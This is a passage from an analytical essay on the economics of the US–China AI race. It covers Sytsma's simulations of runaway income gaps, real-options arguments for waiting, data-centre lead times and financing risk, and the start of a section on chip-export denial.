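Sytsma illustrates the model with invented sets of values. Three of them have a negative λx, including these two:

| | λx | λz | λh | β | ρ | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable gap | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

For the stable gap with scarce hardware, βμ is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010, and λx(λh + μ) is −0.15 × −0.10 = 0.015. The lead doesn't run away, but the two values are so close that it would take around 32 years to halve. For the development flywheel, βμ is 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09, and λx(λh + μ) is −0.20 × −0.10 = 0.02. This lead does run away, even though all three gaps would close quickly without the feedback. With these values, the income gap eventually doubles about every 4.5 years. The gap is a logarithm, so doubling it squares the income ratio. A leader with twice the follower's income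 would have four times as much after 4.5 years, 16 times after nine and 256 times after 13.5.

The gap is stable only because hardware is scarce. With ample hardware, βρ (0.08) exceeds λxλz (0.0225), so the lead would keep growing. That growth couldn't last long without an outside source of hardware, because deployment would soon exceed what the leader could run.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above, including a head start that lasted between three months and two years and then faded. The table shows how many runs were heading back towards equality and how many had reached a 100-fold income gap by year 20. A gap that large requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

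| Head start | Converging, quick investment | 100-fold gap, quick investment | Converging, slow investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

The remaining runs were diverging, but slowly. The leader's income in them was only about 30% higher on average at year 20.

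A longer head start makes a 100-fold gap more common but barely changes how many runs converge, because neither of the two conditions includes a term for the head start. Even a two-year head start fades if the feedback is weak, and three months is enough to start a divergence if the feedback is strong.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had self-accelerating AI (a positive λx). In 80 of the other 82, the gap came mainly from reinvesting income in hardware. Sytsma puts the median time to that gap at about ten years with self-accelerating AI and 14.5 years without it. The few runs without it matter for what a country should build, because a country could match its rival's best models and still fall behind if the rival used AI more widely and invested the proceeds in data centres.

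### Whether the follower can stop it

Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. Under *full-stack denial*, the follower tries to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware. This reverses the roles in American export controls on China, where the leader restricts the follower. Under *ecosystem containment*, the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchasing. Sytsma tested weak, medium and strong versions of each policy, and only on runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap.

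| Type of run | Policy | Avoided, weak | Avoided, medium | Avoided, strong | Average delay if not avoided, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-accelerating AI | Full-stack denial | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% | 1.3 years |
| Self-accelerating AI | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.1 years |
| No self-acceleration | Full-stack denial | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| No self-acceleration | Ecosystem containment | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

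Denial works well when the lead depends on reinvestment, because it weakens several links in the loop at once. It does little against self-accelerating AI, though that result depends heavily on how strong Sytsma assumed the policy to be. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, and λx could be as high as 0.50, so the technology gap usually continues to reinforce itself.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the self-accelerating runs, where strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap about 25% of the time if it began early enough. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

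### How much depends on the assumptions

The simulations can't show how likely a decisive economic advantage is. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight started with a positive λx, which means they assumed self-accelerating AI. Any positive λx meets both conditions for divergence, because within the chosen ranges λz is always negative and λh + μ is never positive.

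The chance of a 100-fold gap depends mostly on λx, which nobody has measured, but it can be roughly recalculated for different assumptions about λx. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, meaning self-accelerating AI, and 1,942 of those (roughly 78%) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 (about 5%) did. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave self-accelerating AI a probability of one in ten would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13%, compared with 51% across all the runs.

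The upper limit for λx is a rough estimate. Sytsma starts from evidence that AI software has been improving as if compute doubled every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. If automated research made this four times as fast, the leader would gain an extra 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this gain matters for the economy and a quarter of that half remains after copying, which gives an upper limit of about 0.53.

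But 0.53 is the amount the gap would grow each year, while the model multiplies λx by the size of the gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, which means the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. At larger gaps, the model makes the gap grow faster than the estimate justifies. Steady growth of 0.53 a year would still produce a 100-fold technology gap in just under nine years, provided the follower did not automate its own research during that time.

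Sytsma chose wide ranges for β and ρ, the parameters that drive the flywheel, because their values have no empirical basis. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and stays under its operators' control. It leaves out alliances and most trade, and treats chips, data centres and energy as a single quantity. Sytsma presents the results as a study of how such a contest could work, not as a forecast.

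The rates at which gaps close in the model also stay the same however wide the gaps become. A follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try, so it might catch up faster. Sytsma notes that building this into the model would make divergence less common, and could make a lead that grows forever level off at a very large size instead.

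## The case for waiting and following

A firm that moves first has to commit before it knows how good a technology will be. A firm that waits may learn what the technology is worth, get better tools, or copy whatever succeeded.

### The option value of waiting

Suppose Alder can build a plant for 100. The plant will be worth either 160 or 60, with equal chances, and Alder will know which in a year. If Alder builds now, the plant is worth 110 on average, a gain of 10. If Alder waits, it builds only if the plant is worth 160, so half the time it gains 60 and half the time it spends nothing. That is an average gain of 30, ignoring interest.

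The extra 20 is the *option value of waiting*, which is what an actor gains by delaying an irreversible investment until it knows more. All of it comes from the bad case, in which waiting lets Alder avoid a loss of 40. The name comes from finance, where an option is the right, but not the duty, to buy something later at an agreed price. Dixit and Pindyck apply this idea to business investment in the textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

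Now suppose a rival might take the whole prize during the year, with probability *p*. Waiting is then worth 30 × (1 − *p*), which falls below 10 only if *p* is more than two thirds. Alder should therefore wait even if doing so carries, for example, a 60% chance of losing the prize.

That result depends on the numbers. If the good outcome were 260 instead of 160, building now would be worth 60 and waiting 80. The option value would still be 20, but Alder should wait only if the chance of losing the prize was below a quarter. The value of waiting also depends on the quality of the information gained, which Dixit and Pindyck describe as better but never complete. In the original example, a forecast that is right three times in four makes waiting worth 17.5 instead of 30. If the forecast is right less than 60% of the time, it has no value.

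Waiting also gives up a year's revenue. In Pindyck's example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year on it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 and waiting a year is worth $386. A 22% chance of losing the market to a rival during that year would cancel the advantage of waiting. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build immediately even without a rival, because the lost revenue would outweigh the benefit of learning the price first.

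### Rivals who both hold back

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) shows that competition between two firms can make both wait longer to start research, even though it nearly destroys the option value of waiting when firms race to adopt a machine. In Weeds's model, each firm can pay a fixed cost to start research on the same patent, and then has the same chance of discovery every year. The patent's value rises and falls unpredictably, and each firm starts when that value gets high enough.

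Once one firm starts, the other starts sooner than it otherwise would, because the leader might make the discovery at any time. The first firm to start therefore chooses when the patent race begins, and both firms may prefer a later date. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away near the end.

The table shows the model's solution for one set of values. The interest rate is 5%, each firm doing research has a 5% chance of success a year, and the patent's value is very volatile (50% a year) with no upward trend.

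| Who starts research | Patent's value at the start, as a multiple of the research cost |
|---|---|
| First of two firms that race | 4.2 |
| Second of two firms that race | 8.7 |
| A firm with no rival | 8.5 |
| Two firms that hold back together | 12.8 |

Two firms that hold back together start later than a firm with no rival would, because each will have to share its chances of success. Both do better by waiting than by racing. But racing is also an equilibrium, so each firm has to trust the other to wait.

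If a firm working alone could expect to make the discovery in one year instead of 20, firms could no longer trust each other to wait, because starting alone would be too profitable. Weeds finds that joint delay is more likely when research is slow, the value of success is volatile and interest rates are high. Firms in a quiet speculative field may therefore still be interested, and may all start at once when the prize gets big enough.

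### Entering later with a better product

Delay can also improve the product. In *Better Late Than Early*, Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) model two firms developing the same new technology. Each firm can launch only once, and its product's quality rises steadily until launch and is then fixed.

Two competing firms may both try to launch early, in which case the threat of preemption uses up the gains. Alternatively, one firm may launch a basic product and have the market to itself for a while, and the other may launch a better product later and earn more in total. The firms rush if leading becomes more profitable than following before the leader's ideal launch date. If leading becomes more profitable only after that date, the leader can launch when it likes, because its rival would rather follow.

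The second outcome is possible only if customers differ enough in how much they will pay for quality that the two products don't compete too closely. Solving the paper's worked example shows that the keenest customers must value quality about 30 times as much as the least keen. Even then, the later firm earns at most 3.5% more than the earlier one. With an interest rate of 10%, the first firm launches after about seven and a half years and the second ten years after that. Waiting could be more profitable in other markets, but this example only weakly supports the paper's title.

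When following is more profitable than leading, neither firm wants to launch first. Dutta and colleagues argue that an established firm with modest profits from an older product may have to do so. A newcomer has no old sales to lose, so its ideal launch date comes earlier. If the newcomer lets that date pass, the established firm can conclude that the newcomer intends to follow, and does best to launch first. If the established firm's profits from the older product are large enough, the newcomer launches first.

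### Waiting for faster tools

A firm that knows exactly what it wants to do can still gain by waiting if its tools are improving quickly. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues analyze this for computing in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). They assume that a researcher with a fixed budget buys one computer, and that the speed this budget buys grows at a steady rate.

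Let *N* be the number of years a calculation would take on today's computer, and let *r* be the growth rate of computing speed. A researcher who waits *s* years before buying a computer finishes after

*s* + *N*e^(−*rs*)

years. Waiting slightly longer delays the start but shortens the calculation. The two effects balance when *rN*e^(−*rs*) = 1, which gives

*s* = ln(*rN*)/*r*

The best wait is positive only if *N*, the time the calculation would take today, is greater than 1/*r*. Longer calculations should therefore be delayed, and shorter ones should start immediately. After the best wait, a delayed calculation always takes 1/*r* to run.

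If speed doubles every two years, *r* is 0.347 and 1/*r* is about 2.9 years. A calculation that would take six years on today's computers should start after 2.1 years. It then takes 2.9 years and finishes in year 5, a year ahead of one started immediately. A researcher who starts immediately is a third of the way through before the one who waits has bought a computer, and stays ahead until just after year 4. Waiting saves much more time on longer jobs. A 20-year calculation should start after 5.6 years and would finish less than 8.5 years from now.

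The rule fails if the researcher can start on an old machine and afford to move the work to a faster one later. It also assumes that progress will continue. *Simulations* (2012), which uses the same reasoning, warns that Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, is only an extrapolation and will eventually fail. If speeds stopped improving on the day the wait began, the six-year calculation would finish after 8.1 years. Part of the improvement in tools can also come from manufacturers' experience, which requires somebody to buy the early, expensive versions.

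### The limit on AI training runs

In 2022 Epoch AI's researchers used this reasoning to estimate how long it could make sense to train an AI model. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer with a fixed deadline *T* who buys chips and starts training at time *S*. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at rate *g*, total computation is proportional to

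e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

This is greatest when *T* − *S* = 1/*g*. A developer that started earlier would be stuck with worse chips, while one that started later would run out of time. The answer depends on what else improves during the wait:

| What improves with time | Best length of a training run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and software | 1.2 years |
| Chips, software and budget, with new chips added during training | 10.2 months |
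| Chips, software and budget, with no chips added | 6.5 months |

The 10.2-month figure was added in 2026, but all four figures use growth rates from 2022 or earlier. The three that include software progress use an estimate of it from image recognition. A later update by Epoch AI estimated software progress at a factor of 3 a year and chip progress at a factor of 1.35, which gives a limit of 8.6 months. Training times were then growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, a trend that would bring them to the limit around May 2027.

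Developers don't seem to plan this way, though. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* covers 95 training runs. The longest took six months, which is within most of the original limits. But the chips they used had been out for an average of two and a half years, so developers could have had better hardware without waiting. In a later reply, one of Epoch AI's researchers defended the limit of about a year, but accepted that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. Competition seems to have more effect on the length of runs than any limit that faster tools may set.

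### Letting somebody else go first

Waiting a year was valuable to Alder because it would learn what the plant was worth. Often firms can learn this only if somebody builds a plant. If Birch builds one, Birch can expect to gain 10, while Alder can watch and expect to gain 30, provided there is room for a second plant. If each waits for the other to build, neither learns what a plant is worth.

Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, list four advantages of entering late. Late entrants can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, for instance by copying a design that took years to get right. They face less uncertainty about the technology and the market. A sudden change in technology may let them enter, as new generations of memory chips did. Established firms may also be slow to adapt when conditions change.

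A follower can plan to copy the pioneer, but it can't count on a sudden change in technology or a complacent rival. Copying alone can save a lot, because the follower may be able to skip many of the pioneer's experiments. But the follower still needs enough skill to use what it learns, and it has to enter before customers are locked in. Estimates of how often pioneers fail vary widely, even in commercial markets.

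### Adoption instead of invention

The argument for following can go further for countries, because the country that invents a technology may not gain the most from it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which can improve work in almost every industry. These technologies take decades to spread, and the country that adopts them most widely gains more than the one that dominates the newest industry. Ding argues that wide adoption depends less on star scientists than on a large supply of ordinary engineers who can put the technology to use.

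Ding compares Germany and the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led the world in chemistry and dominated synthetic dye production. The United States was better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through industries from guns and sewing machines to bicycles, and it trained many mechanical engineers. The United States, rather than Germany, overtook Britain as the leading economic power.

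The comparison is a good counterexample to the idea that the leader in the most advanced industry must win. It can't show how much of the United States' success was due to adoption, because the country also had a larger population and home market, and abundant natural resources. It also doesn't support waiting in general, because a country that follows Ding's advice can let others invent but should hurry to train engineers and get the technology into use.

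### China's bet on adoption

China's approach to AI looks like a current example. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting that the most capable models will bring a strategic advantage nobody can challenge, while China bets that wide adoption and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more.

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) says that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve many industries and are not mainly aiming for AGI. The government's "AI Plus" initiative promotes its use in manufacturing, health care, education and other fields. Chinese companies also release many open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Robots are another priority. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

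Chan attributes this approach partly to shortages of compute and capital. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025. With fewer advanced chips, Chinese developers have worked hard to make models cheap to run, for example by using only part of a model for each piece of text. Some have also trained on the outputs of American models.

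But the chip shortage can't fully explain China's focus on adoption. Chan notes that China already planned in 2017 to bring AI into many industries, five years before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips. According to JPMorganChase, the same plan also set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek and Alibaba also say they want to build AGI. China seems to have wanted both leadership and wide adoption, and the chip shortage made adoption easier to pursue than leadership.

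It is unclear whether China is ahead in AI adoption. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares three surveys. SAS and Coleman Parkes found in 2024 that 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. McKinsey found in 2025 that use was about equal in Greater China and North America. Later that year Microsoft put the share of working-age people using AI at 15.4% in China and 26.3% in the United States.

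The evidence on factories is stronger, though less so than it first appears. China had about 2 million factory robots in 2024, over five times as many as the United States. But its working-age population is also more than four times as large, so it has only about 16% more robots per working-age person. CSIS adds that China's slow adoption of cloud computing makes AI harder to roll out. Ding has argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, which would make adoption an odd bet for China.

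Both bets could go wrong. CSIS warns that the American bet depends on investors continuing to pay for data centres in the hope of later productivity gains. China's could fail if the industries it supports grow too slowly. Wide adoption doesn't guarantee profits. In China's electric car industry, where many subsidised firms compete, total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024.

### When it is costly to be last

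A follower may do well for a while after its rival moves and still regret having waited. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) models this problem. In an ordinary war of attrition, both sides lose money while they wait, and the one that holds out longer wins a prize. In the reverse version, both sides make money while they wait. When one moves, the other may earn even more for a time, but it pays a penalty for being last.

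A company may keep selling an old product because its replacement would take away those sales. Two shops can also profit from waiting if they hold old stock of the same product after the cost of replacing it has risen. Each must eventually raise its price, and the first to do so loses its customers to the other. The other shop then sells twice as much, but its stock runs down faster, which shortens the time it can wait. If it has too little left, it may have to disappoint customers or make emergency purchases.

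Each firm chooses its date in advance and sticks to it. If Alder plans to move before Birch, it can gain by moving slightly later, so long as it still goes first. If both plan to move on the same day, each can gain by going slightly earlier. No pair of fixed dates is therefore stable, and in equilibrium the firms choose their dates at random. If *g* is a firm's monthly income while both wait, *d* is the proportion by which that income rises once the rival has moved, and Λ is a constant penalty, they choose from a period that lasts

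(Λ/*g*) × ln(1 + *d*)/*d*

months and ends at the last possible date.

Suppose a firm can wait for at most 12 months, earns 1 a month, and would earn 2 a month after its rival moved. If the penalty for being last is 6, nobody moves until nearly the end of month 8. If the penalty is 12, firms may start to move before the end of month 4. A bigger reward for following delays the first moves. With a penalty of 6 and no rise in income after the rival moves, they could come after six months rather than nearly eight.

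The result depends on firms keeping to their planned dates. A firm that could freely change its plan after seeing its rival move might behave differently. The model also assumes that a firm incurs the full penalty as soon as its rival moves, so it can't avoid the penalty by following quickly. This assumption fits a shop that is already short of stock better than a developer that could copy a rival's new model within weeks. Stańczak and Struski suggest that reserved AI compute that can't be renewed might work like the shops' stock, but they don't model that case.

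## The case for building capacity before it is needed

A company that waits can copy a rival's published method within months, but a power station takes years to build. If working data centres will decide the contest, a company has to order them long before it knows how many it will want. The case for ordering early is that a competitor should hold the scarce inputs when the contest is decided, even if its products are worse than its rivals' until then.

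### The slowest input sets the date

Running AI takes chips, a building to put them in, and electricity, and a shortage of any one leaves some of the others unused. A developer with chips that need 100 megawatts (MW) but only 40 MW of power can run just 40% of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* extends this point to data and skilled people.

Lead times for these inputs differ widely. The first figure in this table is the length of the longest of the 95 training runs mentioned earlier. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the rest.

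| Step | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Training a model | Up to 6 months |
| Getting equipment for on-site power in the US | 1 to 2 years |
| Getting a large gas turbine (about 50 MW or more) | 2 to 3 years or more |
| Getting a large transformer in North America | Over 2 years on average, and up to 5 |
| Opening the first part of a US data centre with its own power | 18 months |
| Opening the first part of a US data centre on the grid | 30 months |
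| Going from first operation to full capacity | 12 months |
| Connecting a new US power source of over 20 MW | 30 months for approval, then 35 to start operating |

Chip factories also take years to build, so in the meantime developers have to share what the existing ones can make.

Suppose a developer wants to start training a model in July 2030, using all of a new data centre. If the site runs on grid power, work has to start by January 2027. If it also needs a new power station, the developer should have applied to connect one in about February 2025. But the developer can leave most decisions about the model until 2030.

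The data centre estimates involve a good deal of judgement. Phillips-Robins and colleagues started with Epoch AI's records of 23 large American sites, 20 of which had start dates. Sites with their own power took 13 months on average, and sites on the grid took 25. They raised both figures by five months because queues for power were growing and the records might favour unusually fast projects. They put the overall average at 24 months in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They are less confident in the figures for the other countries than in the American one.

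Individual projects vary much more. The first phase of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, took 13 to 16 months, depending on the estimate. The company Colt opened a smaller data centre in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

Lead times also get longer when everybody builds at once. A large transformer took about a year to arrive before the COVID-19 pandemic and takes longer now. Connecting a new power source to the American grid took less than two years in the early 2000s and five years in 2023. GE Vernova, one of the biggest turbine makers, says it has sold out through 2028. A company that waits until the need is obvious therefore joins the queue when it is longest, behind rivals that ordered earlier.

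### A narrow window

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that democracies have only a short time to secure their lead. In 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, China had 14% and the European Union less than 5%. But American grids have little spare capacity, and public opposition to data centres is growing. China generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. It has enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make.

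They recommend that the United States and its allies remove the obstacles that slow construction and build together, since allies can supply land, power and capital that America lacks. They want democracies to gain ground on authoritarian countries and do not call for the whole world to build faster.

For now, China is short of chips. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that put American production in 2026 at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips. The same estimates put production by Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1% to 2% of the American total.

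The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei and still finds it falling further behind Nvidia. Even if Huawei increased its AI chip production fivefold, from 800,000 in 2025 to 4 million in 2027, its output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's computing power to 2%, because Nvidia's would grow much faster.

America's lead over China is smaller in available compute than in chip production. *America and China*, Dan Wang's essay for Freedom Frequency, puts American compute at about seven times China's. If China had to rely on its own chips, that ratio would rise as new chips replaced old ones.

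This makes the window look less narrow, at least until 2027. The case for hurrying has to rest mainly on power and politics, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues don't say when either would make the United States lose its lead. American models are still only months ahead, so most of the value of the country's extra compute would have to come later or from serving more users.

### What a year's delay costs

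Phillips-Robins and colleagues also built a financial model to find out how much speed is worth to a data centre's owner. The model covers 12 years at an imaginary 100 MW site. The owner initially charges $10 an hour for each of its Nvidia GB200 chips, which are in use 70% of the time. Prices fall as newer chips come out, and the owner replaces the chips every four years.

The model subtracts costs and taxes, then adds a final value for the business equal to eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. It discounts future cash flows at about 6% a year after inflation. On this basis, an American site is worth roughly $10 billion.

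| Change | Loss in value for an American site |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of the cost | $172 million |
| Owner can no longer deduct equipment costs from tax immediately | $61 million |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that governments should concentrate on permits and grid connections, and that electricity subsidies are likely to waste money.

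The site brings in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so one might expect a year's delay to cost over $2 billion. But the model postpones this revenue and does not cancel it. Receiving $10 billion a year late, at 6% interest, costs

$10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06) ≈ $566 million

which is almost exactly the loss in the table. The $550 million therefore seems to leave out anything a developer gains by getting ahead of its rivals, although Phillips-Robins and colleagues give that as another reason for speed. In a close race, a delay could cost much more.

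Misjudging demand is also expensive in the model. Raising long-run revenue by 5% raises the site's value by about 8.5%. If a shortfall lowers the value at the same rate, earning about 3% less than expected reduces it as much as opening a year late.

Small delays can change which country is the best place to build. The UAE ranks first of the ten countries in the model, 3.5% ahead of the United States, mainly because projects there are fast. A one-year delay would move the United States from second place to fifth.

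That ranking does not account for the war between the United States and Iran. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain, and a company can't move a data centre when the region around it becomes dangerous. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a long war, with a one-year construction delay and higher building and insurance costs, would put the UAE sixth, 7.8% behind the United States.

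### When demand arrives late

The main objection to building early is that nobody knows when capacity will be decisive. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by years, but a builder has to decide now how much to build.

Suppose customers want 1 unit of Birch's computing capacity today, and Birch expects demand to triple every year. New capacity takes two years to build, so Birch orders enough to have 9 units by then. If the growth arrives a year late, customers want only 3 units when the capacity opens, and two thirds of it sits unused.

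Whether the order was a mistake depends on costs and prices. Let *c* be the yearly cost of owning a unit, used or not, and *r* the yearly revenue from a unit in use. If Birch orders 9 units instead of 3, the extra 6 cost 6*c* for certain and bring in 6*r* only if growth comes on time. Looking at that year alone, Birch should order 9 if the chance of growth coming on time is greater than

*c*/*r*

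With a *c* of 1 and an *r* of 1.5, Birch's profit in the first year is:

| Capacity | Growth on time (demand of 9) | Growth a year late (demand of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 units | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| 3 units | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Birch should choose 9 units only if the chance that growth comes on time is more than two thirds. If a unit in use brought in 3 instead of 1.5, a chance of just over one third would be enough. A company with high margins can therefore sensibly order more than it will probably need.

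If growth is only a year late, Birch can recover. Demand reaches 9 the following year, and Birch earns 4.5, the amount it lost. But during the bad year its costs are 9 and its revenue is 4.5, so it needs savings or a lender willing to wait. Its chips are also a year older by the time they are in full use, and will probably earn less.

A longer lead time makes mistakes about the growth rate more expensive. If a company expects demand to triple every year and it only doubles, an order placed two years ahead leaves 56% of capacity idle, and one placed four years ahead leaves 80% idle. Companies have to order power before chips, so they order it when they know least about how much they will need.

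Ordering too little is also risky. If Birch has 3 units and demand is 9, it has to turn away two thirds of the business, and new capacity takes another two years. Alder may win those customers and keep them.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company's biggest issue was too little power, "not a compute glut". This suggests that Microsoft had underestimated its need for power, which takes longer to obtain than chips, but it doesn't show that demand will keep growing fast enough to use all the computing capacity now under construction. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, or roughly 2% of the country's output.

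Nobody knows which inputs will be scarce when it matters. If wide adoption matters most, as Chinese policymakers seem to expect, a country may need engineers and robots more than extra compute.

### Building with borrowed money

Debt makes a year of delayed demand harder to survive. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) warns that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a customer that uses the money to buy its chips. If the customer then fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and its future sales to that customer.

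The Bank credits AI investment with supporting global growth, but says that investors have repeatedly changed their minds about AI companies' future earnings, and that uncertainty over the pace of data-centre construction has made asset prices more volatile.

The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

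Bonds are only part of what these companies may have to pay. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank puts the total potential exposure of six companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, at just over $4 trillion, counting existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. This is not a forecast of losses, but a company with a lease or a purchase commitment generally has to pay even if it has few customers.

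The risk to each builder also depends on what the others do. If Alder had ordered too little, Birch could rent its 6 idle units to Alder. If Alder had relied on the same forecast as Birch, both would have idle capacity and neither could rent it to the other. The owner of Pindyck's steel plant had the same problem.

The Carnegie model assumes that a big technology company pays for the data centre out of its own cash flow. Other builders may face higher costs of capital. Money received a year late loses about 9% of its value at 10% interest, compared with just under 6% at 6% interest. A builder with higher capital costs therefore has more reason to hurry, but it also has less room for error if demand is lower than expected.

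### Ways to limit the damage

A builder can reduce its risk by committing in stages. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Bank of America research finding that chips and other IT equipment make up about 80% of the cost of building a data centre. This equipment usually arrives at the end of construction. The builder can therefore start early on the part that takes longest, which is fairly cheap, and put off most of the spending.

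Suppose a unit of capacity costs 1 to build: 0.2 for the site and its power equipment, and 0.8 for chips. Instead of ordering 9 complete units, Birch could prepare a site big enough for 9 and wait a year before ordering chips. By then it would know whether demand had started to triple.

| Plan | Total spending if growth is on time | Total spending if growth is a year late | Spending on idle capacity if growth is late |
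|---|---|---|---|
| Order everything at the start | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Prepare the site, then order chips | 9 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

Preparing the site first reduces the money in idle capacity by 80%. If growth comes on time, Birch can still serve everyone, and its chips may be better than those available a year earlier.

The plan works only if Birch can get chips within a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that longer contracts with chip designers may fix delivery dates in advance, in which case chips could sit in warehouses while a site waits for power. If many developers keep half-empty sites, they may all order chips at once and have to queue. The plan is also of little use to a Chinese developer that has plenty of power but can't get enough chips.

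Governments can prepare sites too. France has already dealt with land permits at 12 sites and has found four more, near power stations, that could connect to the grid almost immediately. The United Kingdom's AI Growth Zones are meant to speed up grid connections by up to five years. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants similar zones in the United States, with permits and clean power arranged in advance. The US government's AI Action Plan does part of this by telling agencies to look for suitable federal and military land.

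Keeping options open can delay other builders, though. A place in the queue for grid power costs little, so developers apply for more places than they need. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two thirds of data centres' requests for power disappear when developers have to pay. Until then, these requests hold up projects that are ready to go ahead. Fees would discourage excess requests, and a market in queue places would let the most valuable projects connect first.

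Builders also lose less if they can put idle assets to another use. A power station can supply homes and factories. If demand comes later than expected, a developer can use its spare chips for experiments, including safety research, or rent them out. But the experiments don't bring in cash to repay a loan, and rents will be low if other developers have spare chips too.

A more direct remedy is to shorten lead times. On-site power can bring a data centre's opening forward by a year or more, although it usually costs more than grid power. The Texas grid operator lets new power stations connect before it has finished upgrading its lines, and limits their output when the lines are full. It connects projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the United States. Data centres can also help by using less power at busy times. The International Energy Agency estimates that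 if they could reduce their demand for grid power 1% of the time, the United States and the European Union would have room for about 110,000 MW of new data centres.

With shorter lead times, builders would not have to forecast as far ahead. If Birch expects demand to triple each year and it only doubles, an order placed one year ahead leaves a third of capacity idle, while an order placed four years ahead leaves 80% idle.

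## The case for slowing the rival

A leader can also extend its lead by slowing its rival, a strategy called *denial*. The rival catches up later, even if the leader moves no faster.

Suppose two AI developers each make 12 equal steps of progress a year, and the follower is six steps, or six months, behind. The leader's government then cuts off some of the follower's chips, and the follower slows to nine steps a year. The lead immediately grows to eight months, because the follower now takes longer to make the same six steps. After two years, the follower is 12 steps behind and the lead is 16 months. If the leader had instead sped up to 15 steps a year, the gap after two years would also be 12 steps, but the lead would be only 12 months, because the follower would still be making 12 steps a year.

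Denial works only if the follower needs what the leader withholds and can't get it elsewhere. It also costs the leader sales and gives the follower a strong reason to build its own supply.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

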